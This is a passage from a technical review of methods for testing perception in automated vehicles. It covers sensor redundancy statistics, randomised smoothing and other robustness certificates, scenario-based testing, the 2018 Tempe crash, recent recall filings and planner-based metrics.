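Berk and colleagues put the necessary test effort at around 1,000 hours per sensor, which a manufacturer can manage.

The reduction depends almost entirely on the sensors' errors being independent. They model dependent errors with a beta-binomial distribution, in which ρ is roughly the probability that one sensor errs when another does. The first and last rows below correspond to the cases they discuss, and the middle rows apply the same model to other correlations. The hours follow from the 3/n rule.

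| Correlation between sensor errors | Permitted errors per sensor and hour | Error-free test hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 1,900 |
| 0.001 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 million |
| 0.01 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 89 million |
| 0.1 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 790 million |
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

Berk and colleagues argue that radar, camera and lidar work on different physical principles, so their errors should be only weakly dependent, and that using them together still clearly reduces the testing needed when dependence is weak. It does, but a correlation of 0.01 still leaves 89 million hours of testing. It is also hard to show that the correlation is small. To bound it at 0.001, a team would need about 3,000 independent errors of one sensor, none of them shared by another. At 1.5 × 10⁻³ errors per hour, collecting these would take 2 million hours, unless the team can provoke errors deliberately.

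Redundancy can also disappear temporarily, such as when a camera sees too little at night or dirt covers a lidar. If two sensors remain and the rule requires both to agree, a single failure makes the system miss a pedestrian. If the rule accepts an object from either sensor, a single phantom can make the car brake. Berk and colleagues suggest restricting the automated function in such conditions, adding lighting or cleaning, or repeating the calculation for the share of time with fewer sensors. Their model covers only whether an object exists, not its class, and does not explicitly include errors made when merging the sensors' reports. Some classifications depend on a single kind of sensor, since neither radar nor lidar can detect the colour of a traffic light.

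### Other ways to reduce the test effort

Tests on a proving ground can measure how rain, temperature or light affects a sensor. Engineers then weight the results by how often each condition occurs on the road. This takes less driving than waiting for rare weather, but the engineers have to know the relevant conditions beforehand, and the tests can cover only some of their combinations. Simulation covers far more distance at low cost. Its results are only as accurate as its model of the sensors, and in 2018 Berk and colleagues knew of no simulation method that could validate perception comprehensively.

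Testing in ordinary driving is the most realistic option, but it normally requires expensive reference sensors or manual labels. Berk and colleagues also describe how to learn error rates from a fleet of cars without labels. At each moment, every sensor either reports an object in a given area or does not. A statistical model treats the actual presence of an object as unknown and finds the error rates that best explain how often each pattern of reports occurs. They use this method to estimate the sensors' detection and false-alarm probabilities in a numerical experiment where the simulated truth is known.

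The method gives correct rates only if the model correctly describes the dependence between sensors. Three sensors can produce eight detection patterns, whose frequencies add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent numbers. A model that assumes the sensors err independently has seven unknowns: a detection probability and a false-alarm probability for each sensor, and the share of time an object is present. This leaves no data to test that assumption. If all three sensors miss the same pedestrian, they produce the same pattern as an empty road.

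Test hours from before a software update may not apply to the new version, a problem Berk and colleagues list as unsolved. Their later paper, *Assessing the Safety of Environment Perception in Automated Driving Vehicles* (2020), concludes only that a feasible test effort is "potentially" enough.

### Randomised smoothing around one image

Sampling can also test altered versions of a single image. Randomised smoothing, which earlier served for camera movements, was first developed for noise. The random alteration is then independent noise with standard deviation σ, added to every pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the radius formula for this case. In its simplest form, a class with a probability of at least p_A among the noisy copies remains the most common one as long as the alteration is smaller than:

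R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

This is the earlier formula with the runner-up's share set to its maximum, 1 − p_A. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

The proof considers the worst-case classifier that still gives the top class with probability p_A on the noisy copies. Its boundary is straight and perpendicular to the alteration. After an alteration of size d, it gives the original class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is below R. R is the largest radius anyone can prove from p_A alone. The proof does not depend on the network's design, so it works for networks much too large for bound propagation.

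For a probability of 0.99 and noise of 0.25, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of that size could alter every value by about 0.4 brightness steps out of 255, or a single value by 148 steps. The guarantee therefore covers faint noise across the whole image or a strong change in a few places, but not the change in brightness when a street gets darker.

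The probabilities have to be estimated from samples. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used 100 noisy copies of each input to guess the top class and another 100,000 to bound its probability with 99.9% confidence. If all n copies get the same class, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/n), which is the 3/n rule applied at a stricter confidence level. Even if the network classifies every noisy copy correctly, 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 3.8σ.

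The smoothed network correctly classified 67% of 500 images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and was provably stable within a radius of 0.5 for 49%. With more noise, it classified 57% correctly and was provably stable within a radius of 2 for 19%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Prediction alone, using 100 noisy copies of the image, took 0.15 seconds, but the system declined to answer for 12% of images.

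The certified radius is also often smaller than the alterations that known attacks need to succeed. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) narrows this gap by combining limits on how quickly the network's output changes near the image with tighter confidence intervals. A 2025 review, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, describes smoothing as feasible for large datasets. Smoothing can, however, shrink the region of images assigned to a class, which the review lists as an open problem.

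### Smoothing a whole detector

Averaging a detector's box coordinates over noisy copies of an image works badly because a few stray boxes can shift the average. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) takes the median of each coordinate instead. With noise of 0.25, any alteration of up to 0.36 leaves the median between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the values from noisy copies of the original image. The method certifies a detection if the worst box within these limits has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the real object and the class stays the same.

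The detector can return different numbers of boxes, in a different order, for each noisy copy. To compare the same object across copies, Chiang and colleagues group the boxes by class and image region and sort them by position. They also remove most of the noise before detection. Because they treat everything from the image to the final list of boxes as one function, the guarantee covers non-maximum suppression, which the proofs for YOLO left out.

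On 5,000 COCO images, smoothing reduced YOLOv3's average precision from 48.7% to about 32%. Its certified average precision was 4.2%, and that of Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN was below 2%. An attack on the smoothed YOLOv3 reduced recall by 1.1%, so the true robustness may be much better than the certified figure, though a stronger attack could do more damage. Each image required 2,000 runs of the detector, which *LipSSD* cites as an obstacle when detections are needed quickly.

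### Searching for rare failures

Smoothing changes the classifier, but a tester can also estimate how often random alterations fool the original network by drawing altered images and counting errors. Measuring a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ this way would take billions of draws. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted multilevel splitting to this problem, breaking a rare event into a series of more common ones.

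For a classifier, let s be the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the right one. The network fails when s reaches 0. With rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to L_K = 0, the failure probability is a product:

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_K₋₁)

The method draws 10,000 altered images, keeps the tenth that come closest to failure and sets the first level at that cutoff. It copies the kept images until there are 10,000 again, moves each copy in small random steps that never take it back below the level, then repeats the selection. If each round keeps a tenth, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes nine rounds.

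Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had already determined whether the network satisfies each of 500 properties. Splitting found failures for all 172 properties that the network can violate, while plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed 8 of them. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling. On an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes and agreed with plain sampling where failures were common enough to compare the two.

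The tester can confirm any failure the method finds by running the network on that image. An estimate of zero is weaker evidence, because the search stops once its estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and its random steps may never reach a small, isolated group of failures. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter decided against the method because it did not appear to offer a formal guarantee with a stated confidence. The estimated probability also depends on the chosen distribution of random alterations, such as uniform noise, which has no direct relation to how often a camera produces those alterations.

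### Guarantees for every pixel at once

Segmentation networks assign a class to every pixel, which makes a separate guarantee for each pixel almost useless. A 720 × 960 image has 691,200 pixels. If each pixel's guarantee has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 69%. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by bounding all outputs together.

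One method runs the network on up to 4,000 randomly altered copies of an image, compresses the outputs to fewer dimensions, and encloses them in a convex hull. For each of 8,000 further copies, it finds the nearest point in the hull and measures how far the actual output lies from that point. Conformal prediction turns these distances into a margin around the hull. A pixel counts as robust if the class predicted for it in the unaltered image has the highest score everywhere within the enlarged set, even if that class is wrong.

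Using 8,000 copies guarantees, with 99.7% confidence, that at least 99.9% of random alterations produce outputs within the set. This took 18 minutes per image on average for a road-scene network with 12.5 million parameters. A simpler version with a weaker guarantee of 99% needed 921 copies and 3.5 minutes for a network with 66 million parameters and images of 1024 × 2048 pixels. By comparison, *LipSSD* cites a runway detector certified by interval bounds on images of 128 × 128 pixels.

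The main experiments darkened randomly chosen bright pixels. One in a thousand such alterations may still break the limits, and an attacker could search for those.

### Confidence scores under attack

An attack can make a classifier's confidence scores less reliable without changing any predicted class, so monitoring accuracy would not reveal it. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) changed ImageNet images by at most 2/255 per pixel value. They lowered the score of the true class as far as possible while keeping the top class the same, which raised the calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%. For a network trained to resist attacks, another version of the attack raised the error from 9.0% to 13.5%.

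To limit the damage, they start from a smoothed classifier whose class is certified and whose score provably stays between l and u. The worst Brier score then has a simple formula, because every correct prediction gets its lowest score and every wrong one its highest:

worst Brier score = (1 / N) · [ Σ (1 − lᵢ)² over correct predictions + Σ uᵢ² over wrong predictions ]

The worst calibration error is harder to find because a changed score can move a prediction into another bin. Emde and colleagues use an optimisation program to search for the worst combination of scores and bins. The program may miss the true maximum, so its result is an estimate rather than a strict upper bound. The table gives this estimate for networks on CIFAR-10.

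| Radius | Certified accuracy | Worst calibration error found, ordinary robust training | Worst calibration error found, training against calibration attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

The errors cover only predictions whose class is certified. At a radius of 0.5, an assessor could rely on the predicted class but very little on its score.

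Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, need neither smoothing nor retraining. For each bin of scores, they add the measured gap between score and accuracy, a sampling margin, and the largest change in score that an alteration of size R might cause:

bound = gap + √(ln(2 / 0.05) / (2m)) + L · R

Here m is the number of predictions in the bin and L is the steepest slope of the score among them. For the 600 detections with a mean score of 0.95 in the earlier example, the first two terms are 0.07 and 0.055, so the bound is at least 0.125 even without an attack.

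The bound held in roughly 90 to 99% of bins in tests on eight kinds of medical image, with transformer networks of three sizes and five kinds of disturbance. The share was much lower and varied widely on three datasets where the test images differed from the calibration images. The bound was also loose, differing from the measured error by about 0.3 to 0.5 on average. Fillioux and colleagues calculate the slope only at the original image, but it can be steeper nearby. Their sampling margin also does not account for predictions that an attack turns from right to wrong. The bound is therefore a useful estimate rather than a strict certificate. Neither group tested its method on object detectors.

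### What a sampled bound and a proof each claim

The methods differ in which alterations they cover and in what can go wrong by chance.

| Method | Claim | Risk from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation | Every image in the set keeps its class | None |
| Randomised smoothing | Every image within the radius keeps its majority class | 0.1% per image |
| Hashemi and colleagues | At least 99.9% of random alterations stay within the limits | 0.3% per image |
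| 30,000 independent road images without an error | At most 1 in 10,000 images is wrong | 5% |

Suppose that a network misclassifies one in a trillion images in a perturbation set. A test with 30,000 random images from the set would almost certainly find no error, but a complete verifier would, given enough time, return a counterexample. Whether such rare errors matter depends on what alters the images. An attacker can search for them, so protection against attacks requires a guarantee about every image. If the alterations arise by chance, as sensor noise does, Webb and colleagues argue that an acceptably small failure probability is enough. The failure probability is also more informative than a counterexample, which shows that a failure exists but not how common failures are.

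Proofs still cover only sets of images that someone has defined. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) notes that formal verification of neural networks still concentrates on local robustness. Sampling can estimate the error rate across the whole operational design domain, but the estimate holds only for the mix of conditions in the sample. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes statistical certificates for regulators. Each certificate applies only to a declared domain, and the running system must detect when it leaves that domain.

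Even within the domain, a sample that tightly bounds the overall error rate can leave rare conditions almost untested. If fog makes up 1% of the driving, 30,000 independent images include about 300 in fog. If the classifier makes no errors on the whole sample, the upper bound on its error rate is 1 in 10,000 overall, but 1 in 100 in fog.

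## Why image-level results do not answer scenario tests

An assessor may know that a detector misses a pedestrian in at most 1 of 10,000 images and still not know how often a car that relies on it would hit someone. Collisions happen in scenarios, which are sequences of scenes over time. The braking example is a scenario that starts when the pedestrian comes into view at 60 m and ends when the car has stopped or hit the pedestrian. In a scenario test, a classification error matters only if it changes the outcome.

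### How engineers build a scenario test

Engineers describe scenarios at several levels of detail, which Hoss and colleagues illustrate with rain. A functional scenario describes the rain in words. A logical scenario represents it as a parameter, such as precipitation in millimetres per hour. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a value, such as 2 mm/h, so that engineers can run it. A common model sorts a scenario's contents into six layers: the road and its signs, roadside structures, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information.

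A logical version of the braking example could vary the pedestrian's walking speed, the position of a parked van, the pedestrian's clothing, the light and the weather. With four values for each, there are 1,024 concrete scenarios. Combinatorial testing can cover every pair of values at least once in only 16 tests. But a failure may require three particular values together, such as a dark coat, night and heavy rain, and the 16 tests include only a quarter of the combinations of clothing, light and weather.

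Engineers choose scenarios using expert knowledge and recorded traffic. Experts can go through each sensor systematically and ask what might disturb it. They can also encode their knowledge in an ontology, a structured description of road users, objects and conditions, from which software generates every combination. Either way, the scenarios cover only what the experts thought of. Software can also cut recorded drives into short pieces and assign each piece to a point in a logical scenario. The recordings show how often each situation occurs, and engineers can test situations more if they are frequent, severe or hard to control.

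The whole vehicle may pass a test simply by avoiding a collision, but perception needs its own criterion. Hoss and colleagues describe a way to derive one. Engineers take a driving scenario, assume it ended in an accident, and work backwards to find what each part of the system would have had to do to prevent it. In the braking example, a car at 50 km/h needs 14 m to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², and it travels another 7 m if the system and brakes take half a second to respond. Perception therefore passes if the pedestrian is in the object list, with the right class and position, by the time the car is 21 m away.

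This limit depends on the scenario. It increases to 31 m on a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², and decreases to 9 m at 30 km/h on a dry road. The same detector can pass in one scenario and fail in the other with identical results on every image.

### Criteria, scenarios and reference data

Hoss and colleagues divide a perception test into criteria with their metrics, scenarios, and reference data that stand in for the truth. People usually create the reference data by labeling the car's own sensor recordings, so the labels can hardly include a pedestrian hidden from the sensors behind a parked van.

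Other sources of reference data have different weaknesses. A pedestrian can carry a satellite positioning unit accurate to a few centimetres in a backpack, but the backpack changes how the person appears to the sensors. A drone can record what is behind the van but not what is under a tree. A majority vote among the car's sensors needs no labels and could cover a whole fleet, but in 2021 Hoss and colleagues knew of no published trial on real vehicle data. The choice of source affects the test result, because failing to detect a person behind the van counts as a miss only if the reference data include that person.

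In their review, Hoss and colleagues concluded that the methods available in 2021 could not yet show that perception was dependable enough for mass-produced driverless cars. Researchers have since filled some of the gaps the review listed. One proposal was to count only errors that make a dangerous situation look safe or a safe one look dangerous, but Hoss and colleagues knew of no practical demonstration of it on real data. The criticality ratings by Kaul and colleagues, described earlier, do something similar on two driving datasets. Hoss and colleagues also found no formal verification of a complete perception system, and later proofs for small detectors cover at least one component. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) measured how well detection metrics predict driving performance. Hoss and colleagues called for a single method in which the criteria,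 scenarios and reference data fit together, and these advances do not yet provide one.

### Scenario catalogues describe movement better than appearance

Scenario-based testing was developed to test planners. A planner receives a list of objects, so two pedestrians who walk the same path at the same speed are the same test for it. For a detector, they are different tests if one wears a white coat and the other a dark one. A thousand simulated runs that change only the pedestrian's trajectory therefore test the detector on just one appearance.

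Hoss and colleagues also found this bias in the tools. The scenario format OpenSCENARIO is designed for testing planners in simulation, and the layer models omit properties such as the surface materials that affect radar reflections. An assessor given a catalogue should therefore check which parameters describe what the sensors receive, such as contrast, glare, clothing and partial occlusion.

Even a catalogue with these parameters samples only some of their values. Neural networks can react strongly to small changes in the weather, so a pass at two fog densities does not guarantee a pass between them. For example, some of the steering errors that Ghalan and colleagues calculated peaked at intermediate strengths.

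### Twenty-eight images of one pedestrian

The car in the braking example takes 2.8 seconds to go from 60 m to 21 m, which gives the detector 28 images. If the detector misses pedestrians in 10% of images, the chance that it misses this pedestrian in all 28 depends on how the misses are spread among pedestrians.

| How the misses are spread | Miss rate per image | Chance of missing all 28 |
|---|---|---|
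| Independently over all images | 10% | 10⁻²⁸ |
| 0.1% of pedestrians always missed, the others independently in 9.9% of images | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% of pedestrians always missed, the others independently in 9.1% of images | 10% | 1% |
| 10% of pedestrians always missed, the others never | 10% | 10% |

A test on unrelated single images cannot distinguish these four detectors. The correlation between images, which earlier reduced the effective sample size, here changes the scenario test result by up to 27 orders of magnitude.

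Real misses tend to persist from one image to the next because their causes persist. A pedestrian who is wearing a dark coat or is half hidden by a van will still be so a tenth of a second later, and the distant pedestrian grows only from 70 pixels high to about 72 between images. The first row is therefore unrealistic, because it assumes that misses are independent. We need data grouped by encounter to tell which of the other rows is closest to reality.

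Image-level results do set one limit, because the detector cannot miss all 28 images more often than it misses the easiest one. If the miss rate is 1% at 21 m, where the pedestrian is about 200 pixels high, the chance of missing all 28 is at most 1%, even if the average miss rate over all distances is 10%. Miss rates by distance are therefore more useful than an average.

However, a first detection at 21 m is too late for a tracker that waits half a second to confirm a new object. With such a tracker, the detector must first find the pedestrian by 28 m, within the first 23 images. Suppose that in 12% of encounters it misses the pedestrian in all 23 of those images and finds the pedestrian in the last five, and that it makes no other errors. Its miss rate per image is still about 10%, but the car brakes too late in 12% of encounters, so a scenario can fail more often than a single image does.

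### From errors in images to errors in driving

Criticality ratings by Kaul and colleagues suggested that most perception errors hardly matter for planning. A detector that misses 10 people in the car's lane is far more dangerous than one that misses 100 people on distant pavements, even though its miss rate is lower.

The tracker changes the errors before they reach the planner. It filters out brief errors but adds some delay, and it can confuse one object with another. Sensor fusion, which combines camera, radar and lidar data, changes the errors again. If radar and lidar both detect the pedestrian, a camera miss may have no consequence. If the sensors give different classes, the fused class depends on rules that a test of the camera's classifier does not cover. The classifier's error rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the error rate of the object list.

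Braking and steering also determine which images the camera takes next. Hoss and colleagues restrict their review to open-loop tests, which replay recorded sensor data, because these allow several perception programs to process the same drive. The car in a replay follows the recorded path whatever the detector reports, so the recording contains none of the images that would result from the car's response. A closed-loop test includes that response. Suppose a doubtful detection has slowed the car to 30 km/h by the time it is 40 m from the pedestrian. The camera then takes 37 more images before the last point at which the car can stop in time, compared with 14 at 50 km/h. A false alarm can also change the images, for instance if braking tilts the camera.

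### The 2018 crash in Tempe

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows that software can detect an object early and still handle it wrongly. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck a woman pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

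The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her from then on. At 45 mph (72 km/h), the car was more than 110 m away when it detected her. Under the braking assumptions above, it would have needed about 39 m to stop. But the system never classified her as a pedestrian. It alternated between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and it assigned no goals to objects in the "other" class. Because the class kept changing, the system could not predict that her path would cross the car's.

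According to KPBS (2019), a public broadcaster, the software identified her 1.2 seconds before the impact as a bicycle moving into the car's path. The car was then about 24 m away, less than the 29 m it would have needed for braking alone. The design did not allow emergency braking in that situation and relied on the human operator, who was looking away from the road. The car hit her at 39 mph.

If an assessor had scored those 5.6 seconds image by image, recall would have been close to 100% under a matching rule that ignores the class, but every image would have counted as a missed pedestrian under a rule that requires the right class. Neither figure measures how often the class changed. A stable but wrong label, such as "bicycle" throughout, might have allowed a better prediction than the alternating labels did.

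A correct label might not have been enough either, because the system was not designed to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its software, as revised after the crash, would have identified her correctly and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. This was the company's own assessment.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the classifier, as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Such safeguards can determine whether a classification error leads to a death, and a test of the classifier leaves them out.

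### What recent recall filings blame

Recall filings to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, also provide evidence of which faults reach the road. Manufacturers reported a range of faults in six filings on automated driving from 2025 and 2026, and they identified a misclassification in only one. These six filings are not a complete count of such recalls.

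In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V585* (2025), the carmaker Rivian attributes a collision at 6 mph in stop-and-go traffic partly to "a misclassification" by its highway assistant, and partly to the driver, who did not brake. The recall covered 24,214 vehicles, and the remedy changed how the software classifies objects in what Rivian calls extremely rare circumstances. In its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, Rivian writes that the software may fail to identify the vehicle ahead correctly. Rivian does not state in either document what the software classified that vehicle as, or for how long, so an outsider cannot tell whether an image-level test would have found the fault.

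A missed detection led Zoox to recall 270 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), an e-scooter rider hit a stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. At very low speed, the software could stop detecting a person lying right next to the vehicle. A test set made up mostly of upright pedestrians ahead of a moving car would contain few such cases, if any. Zoox later recalled 105 robotaxis because their software might not detect heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

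Three Waymo filings involve decisions as well as perception. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that may slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. It attributes this to failing to recognise the zone, wrongly prioritising other hazards, or both.

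Waymo's third filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes the fault to an update that changed how Waymo's software predicts the behaviour of other road users. After the update, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while its lights were still flashing, because the software determined that they were in the bus's way. The filing reports that the sensors remained fully functional. An update outside perception can therefore make a system fail a scenario it used to pass, even if every detection stays the same.

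### Metrics that take the planner into account

One way to narrow the gap is to score perception errors by their effect on the planner. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced the planning KL-divergence (PKL) for this purpose. It uses a planner trained to imitate human drivers, which assigns probabilities to the car's possible movements. The planner runs once with the labelled objects, which gives the probabilities p, and once with the detector's objects, which gives q. In simplified form, the metric is:

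PKL = Σₐ p(a) · ln(p(a) / q(a)), where a runs over the possible movements

Suppose the planner can only brake or continue. It brakes with probability 0.9 if the pedestrian is in the object list and 0.1 if not, so missing the pedestrian gives a PKL of 1.76. If the detector instead misses someone on a distant pavement and the probability of braking changes only from 0.10 to 0.09, the PKL is 0.0006. The metric therefore distinguishes the two misses without a hand-written rule about distance or lanes.

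However, PKL does not distinguish dangerous changes from inconvenient ones. A phantom pedestrian that raises the probability of braking from 0.1 to 0.9 also gives a PKL of 1.76, although needless braking usually does less harm than hitting a person. The score also depends on the planner. If the imitation planner reacts too weakly to pedestrians, missing one will produce a low PKL.

Hoss and colleagues describe a metric called incurred severity. It compares the worst harm that could result if the planner acts on the detector's object list with the worst that could result if it acts on the reference list. If the planner leaves less room for cyclists than for pedestrians, labelling a pedestrian as a cyclist has a positive severity, while the correct label has zero. The original case study covered only classification errors. To turn severity into risk, engineers would also need to know how often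 each scene occurs in real traffic.

Computing incurred severity requires access to the planner's decision rules, which a supplier may not disclose. A later proposal by the same research group replaces the planner's rules with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for safe driving that determines which actions are safe for any object list. A perception error creates a risk if the detector's list permits an action that the reference list rules out. For instance, if the pedestrian is 20 m away but the detector's list gives the distance as 30 m, RSS allows the car to keep its speed when it should already be braking.

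This approach also gives calibrated uncertainty a direct use. Suppose the perception system reports with 95% confidence that a pedestrian is between 29 and 31 m away. If the planner takes only actions that are safe at every distance in that range, its action is safe with at least 95% probability. This guarantee holds only if the stated confidence is accurate.

### How well the metrics predict driving

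The first evidence for PKL was that participants without expert knowledge agreed with it significantly more often than with existing detection metrics. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) then used PKL to score every submission to the nuScenes detection challenge. PKL was somewhat correlated with mean average precision but responded differently to dense traffic, the car's speed, bends and intersections. Hoss and colleagues note that using PKL would have changed the ranking of the submissions considerably. These results do not establish that detectors with better PKL scores would lead to safer driving.

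*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* tested whether detection metrics predict driving performance by connecting detectors to a planner called PlanT and measuring how well the car drove in a closed loop. Ordinary metrics were surprisingly good predictors. The best was the nuScenes Detection Score, which combines mean average precision with errors in properties such as position, size and speed. Mean average precision alone also correlated strongly with driving performance.

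Average displacement error, a planner-based metric that measures how far a planned path lies from a reference path, had a correlation of 0.78 with the overall driving score and 0.77 with the number of collisions. Both correlations were clearly weaker than those for metrics based on mean average precision. The study is not conclusive, because it used a simple driving score and another planner might depend on different object properties. But its results are a reason not to replace detection metrics with planner-based ones alone.

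The result is compatible with the argument that image-level results provide little information about scenarios, because a correlation measures whether vehicles with better detectors tend to drive better. The correlation would be the same if every detector caused ten times as many collisions. Detection metrics can therefore help a developer choose between two detectors, but an assessor can't use them to determine whether either one is safe enough.

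*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared planners' published results on two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores planned paths in an open loop, and Bench2Drive lets the planner drive in a closed loop. For the eight methods with complete results on both, the overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.90, although some methods ranked differently on the two benchmarks. NAVSIM's measure of progress along the route predicted closed-loop success better (0.83) than its measure of avoided collisions (0.45). Very cautious planners ranked highly on NAVSIM but lost points on Bench2Drive for driving slowly or running out of time.

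These correlations are uncertain because they come from only eight methods. The approximate 95% interval for the correlation of 0.90 is about 0.5 to 0.98, and the interval for 0.45 includes zero. The methods are also planners, not detectors. The low correlation for collisions still matters to an assessor, because a benchmark's total score can predict overall driving performance well while its safety component predicts little. The closed-loop score rewards progress, so predicting it is a different task from predicting collisions.

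### Simulating perception errors

A perception error model lets engineers test the planner in a closed loop without rendering images. They run the real perception system on recorded drives and compare its object lists with reference data. Then they fit a statistical model that describes the differences, for example by the average and spread of position errors or the miss rate at each distance. In the simulator, this model randomly shifts, relabels or removes objects in the true object list and passes the result to the planner. If the car slows down for a pedestrian, the next errors match its new distance from them.

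These models can get the timing of errors wrong. If the model removes the pedestrian from each image independently with 10% probability, it will never in practice produce 28 misses in a row. A million simulated encounters would then contain no collision with an undetected pedestrian, but only because of the independence assumption. The model has to reproduce how long misses last as well as how often they occur. One way to do this is with a Markov model, in which the chance of a miss depends on the result for the previous image.

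An error model should also make the driving function behave as it would with real sensor data, according to work cited by Hoss and colleagues. Engineers can check this by running the planner twice on recorded encounters, once with the real object lists and once with modelled ones, and comparing when it brakes. Matching the average position error is not enough, because a rare 10 m error may determine whether the car stops in time.

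Engineers can also inject specific errors instead of drawing them at random. The highway simulations described in the opening section did this by making the vehicle ahead vanish. Such tests measure how sensitive the planner is to an error but not how often the error occurs. Hoss and colleagues point out that engineers would have to recompute safety metrics based on fault injection after even a minor update to the driving function.

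### When the images are simulated

Testing the real detector in a closed loop requires the simulator to render the sensor data too. The simulator also supplies perfect reference data, including the position of a pedestrian hidden behind a van. But real sensors interact with their surroundings in complex ways that are difficult to simulate. Hoss and colleagues mention radar reflections from motorway guardrails, which were still a research topic in 2021 even for dry weather and light traffic.

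Equal error rates in real and simulated images are weak evidence that the simulation is realistic. Suppose engineers recreate 1,000 real images in a simulator, each showing one pedestrian, and the detector misses 100 pedestrians in each set. If the misses are unrelated, the detector will miss only about 10 of the same pedestrians in both sets. The simulator would then reproduce the miss rate but not the causes of the misses, so it could not predict the scenarios in which the detector fails on the road. A better check compares the detector's scores on each real image and its recreation, as well as how long the misses last.

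Each way of testing has drawbacks. Recorded drives contain real images, but the car cannot depart from the recorded path. Engineers can add simulated faults to the recordings and keep most of the real appearance, but the car still cannot leave that path. Simulation lets the car react, but the images are artificial. On a proving ground, the images are real and the car can react, but each scenario takes a lot of work and artificial rain may not resemble real rain. A team can use simulation to select scenarios, then repeat a sample of the passed and failed ones on the proving ground to find out how often the results match.

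### Searching for scenarios that fail

Software can search for failures instead of running a fixed catalogue of scenarios. It runs a scenario, measures how close the car came to a collision, changes the parameters and tries again. In the braking example, it might move the van, darken the coat and lower the sun until the car barely stops in time, then keep changing them in the same direction. Hoss and colleagues also cite a method that calculates how uncertainty passes from one component of the perception system to the next, to identify inputs that leave the object list highly uncertain.

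A search for failing scenarios should use the network that will be in the car. Hoss and colleagues warn that the riskiest scenarios may come from unexpected weaknesses the network has learned, rather than from conditions experts already suspect, such as rain. A new version of the detector may pass scenarios that the old one failed, and fail others that the old one passed.

The search concentrates on difficult cases, so the number of failures it finds does not measure the failure rate. Suppose the car fails in half of all encounters that combine a dark coat, low sun and a van close to the crossing point. If this combination makes up 1 in 100,000 encounters, it adds 1 in 200,000 to the overall failure rate, whether the search has produced 5 examples or 500. The combination's frequency has to come from recorded traffic, where such rare cases are hard to count. As with multilevel splitting, a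 search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, and here the failures may also depend on something the scenario does not vary.

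## Calculating scenario failure from classifier errors

Engineers can also calculate how often a scenario fails from how often the classifier makes errors. They replace the camera and the network with a table, called a probabilistic abstraction of perception, that gives the probability of every possible output for each true state of the world. Combining this table with a model of the controller and the vehicle's motion produces a model of the whole closed loop that is small enough for a computer to analyse completely. This method links image-level results to scenarios more directly than any other so far.

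### From a confusion matrix to a failure probability

The table comes from a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network reports each true state as each other one. If C(s, y) is the number of test images with true state s for which the network reported y, the probability of report y in state s is:

α(y | s) = C(s, y) / Σᵤ C(s, u), where u runs over all possible reports

The controller g chooses an action for each report, and the motion model f calculates the next state from the current state and the action. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is then:

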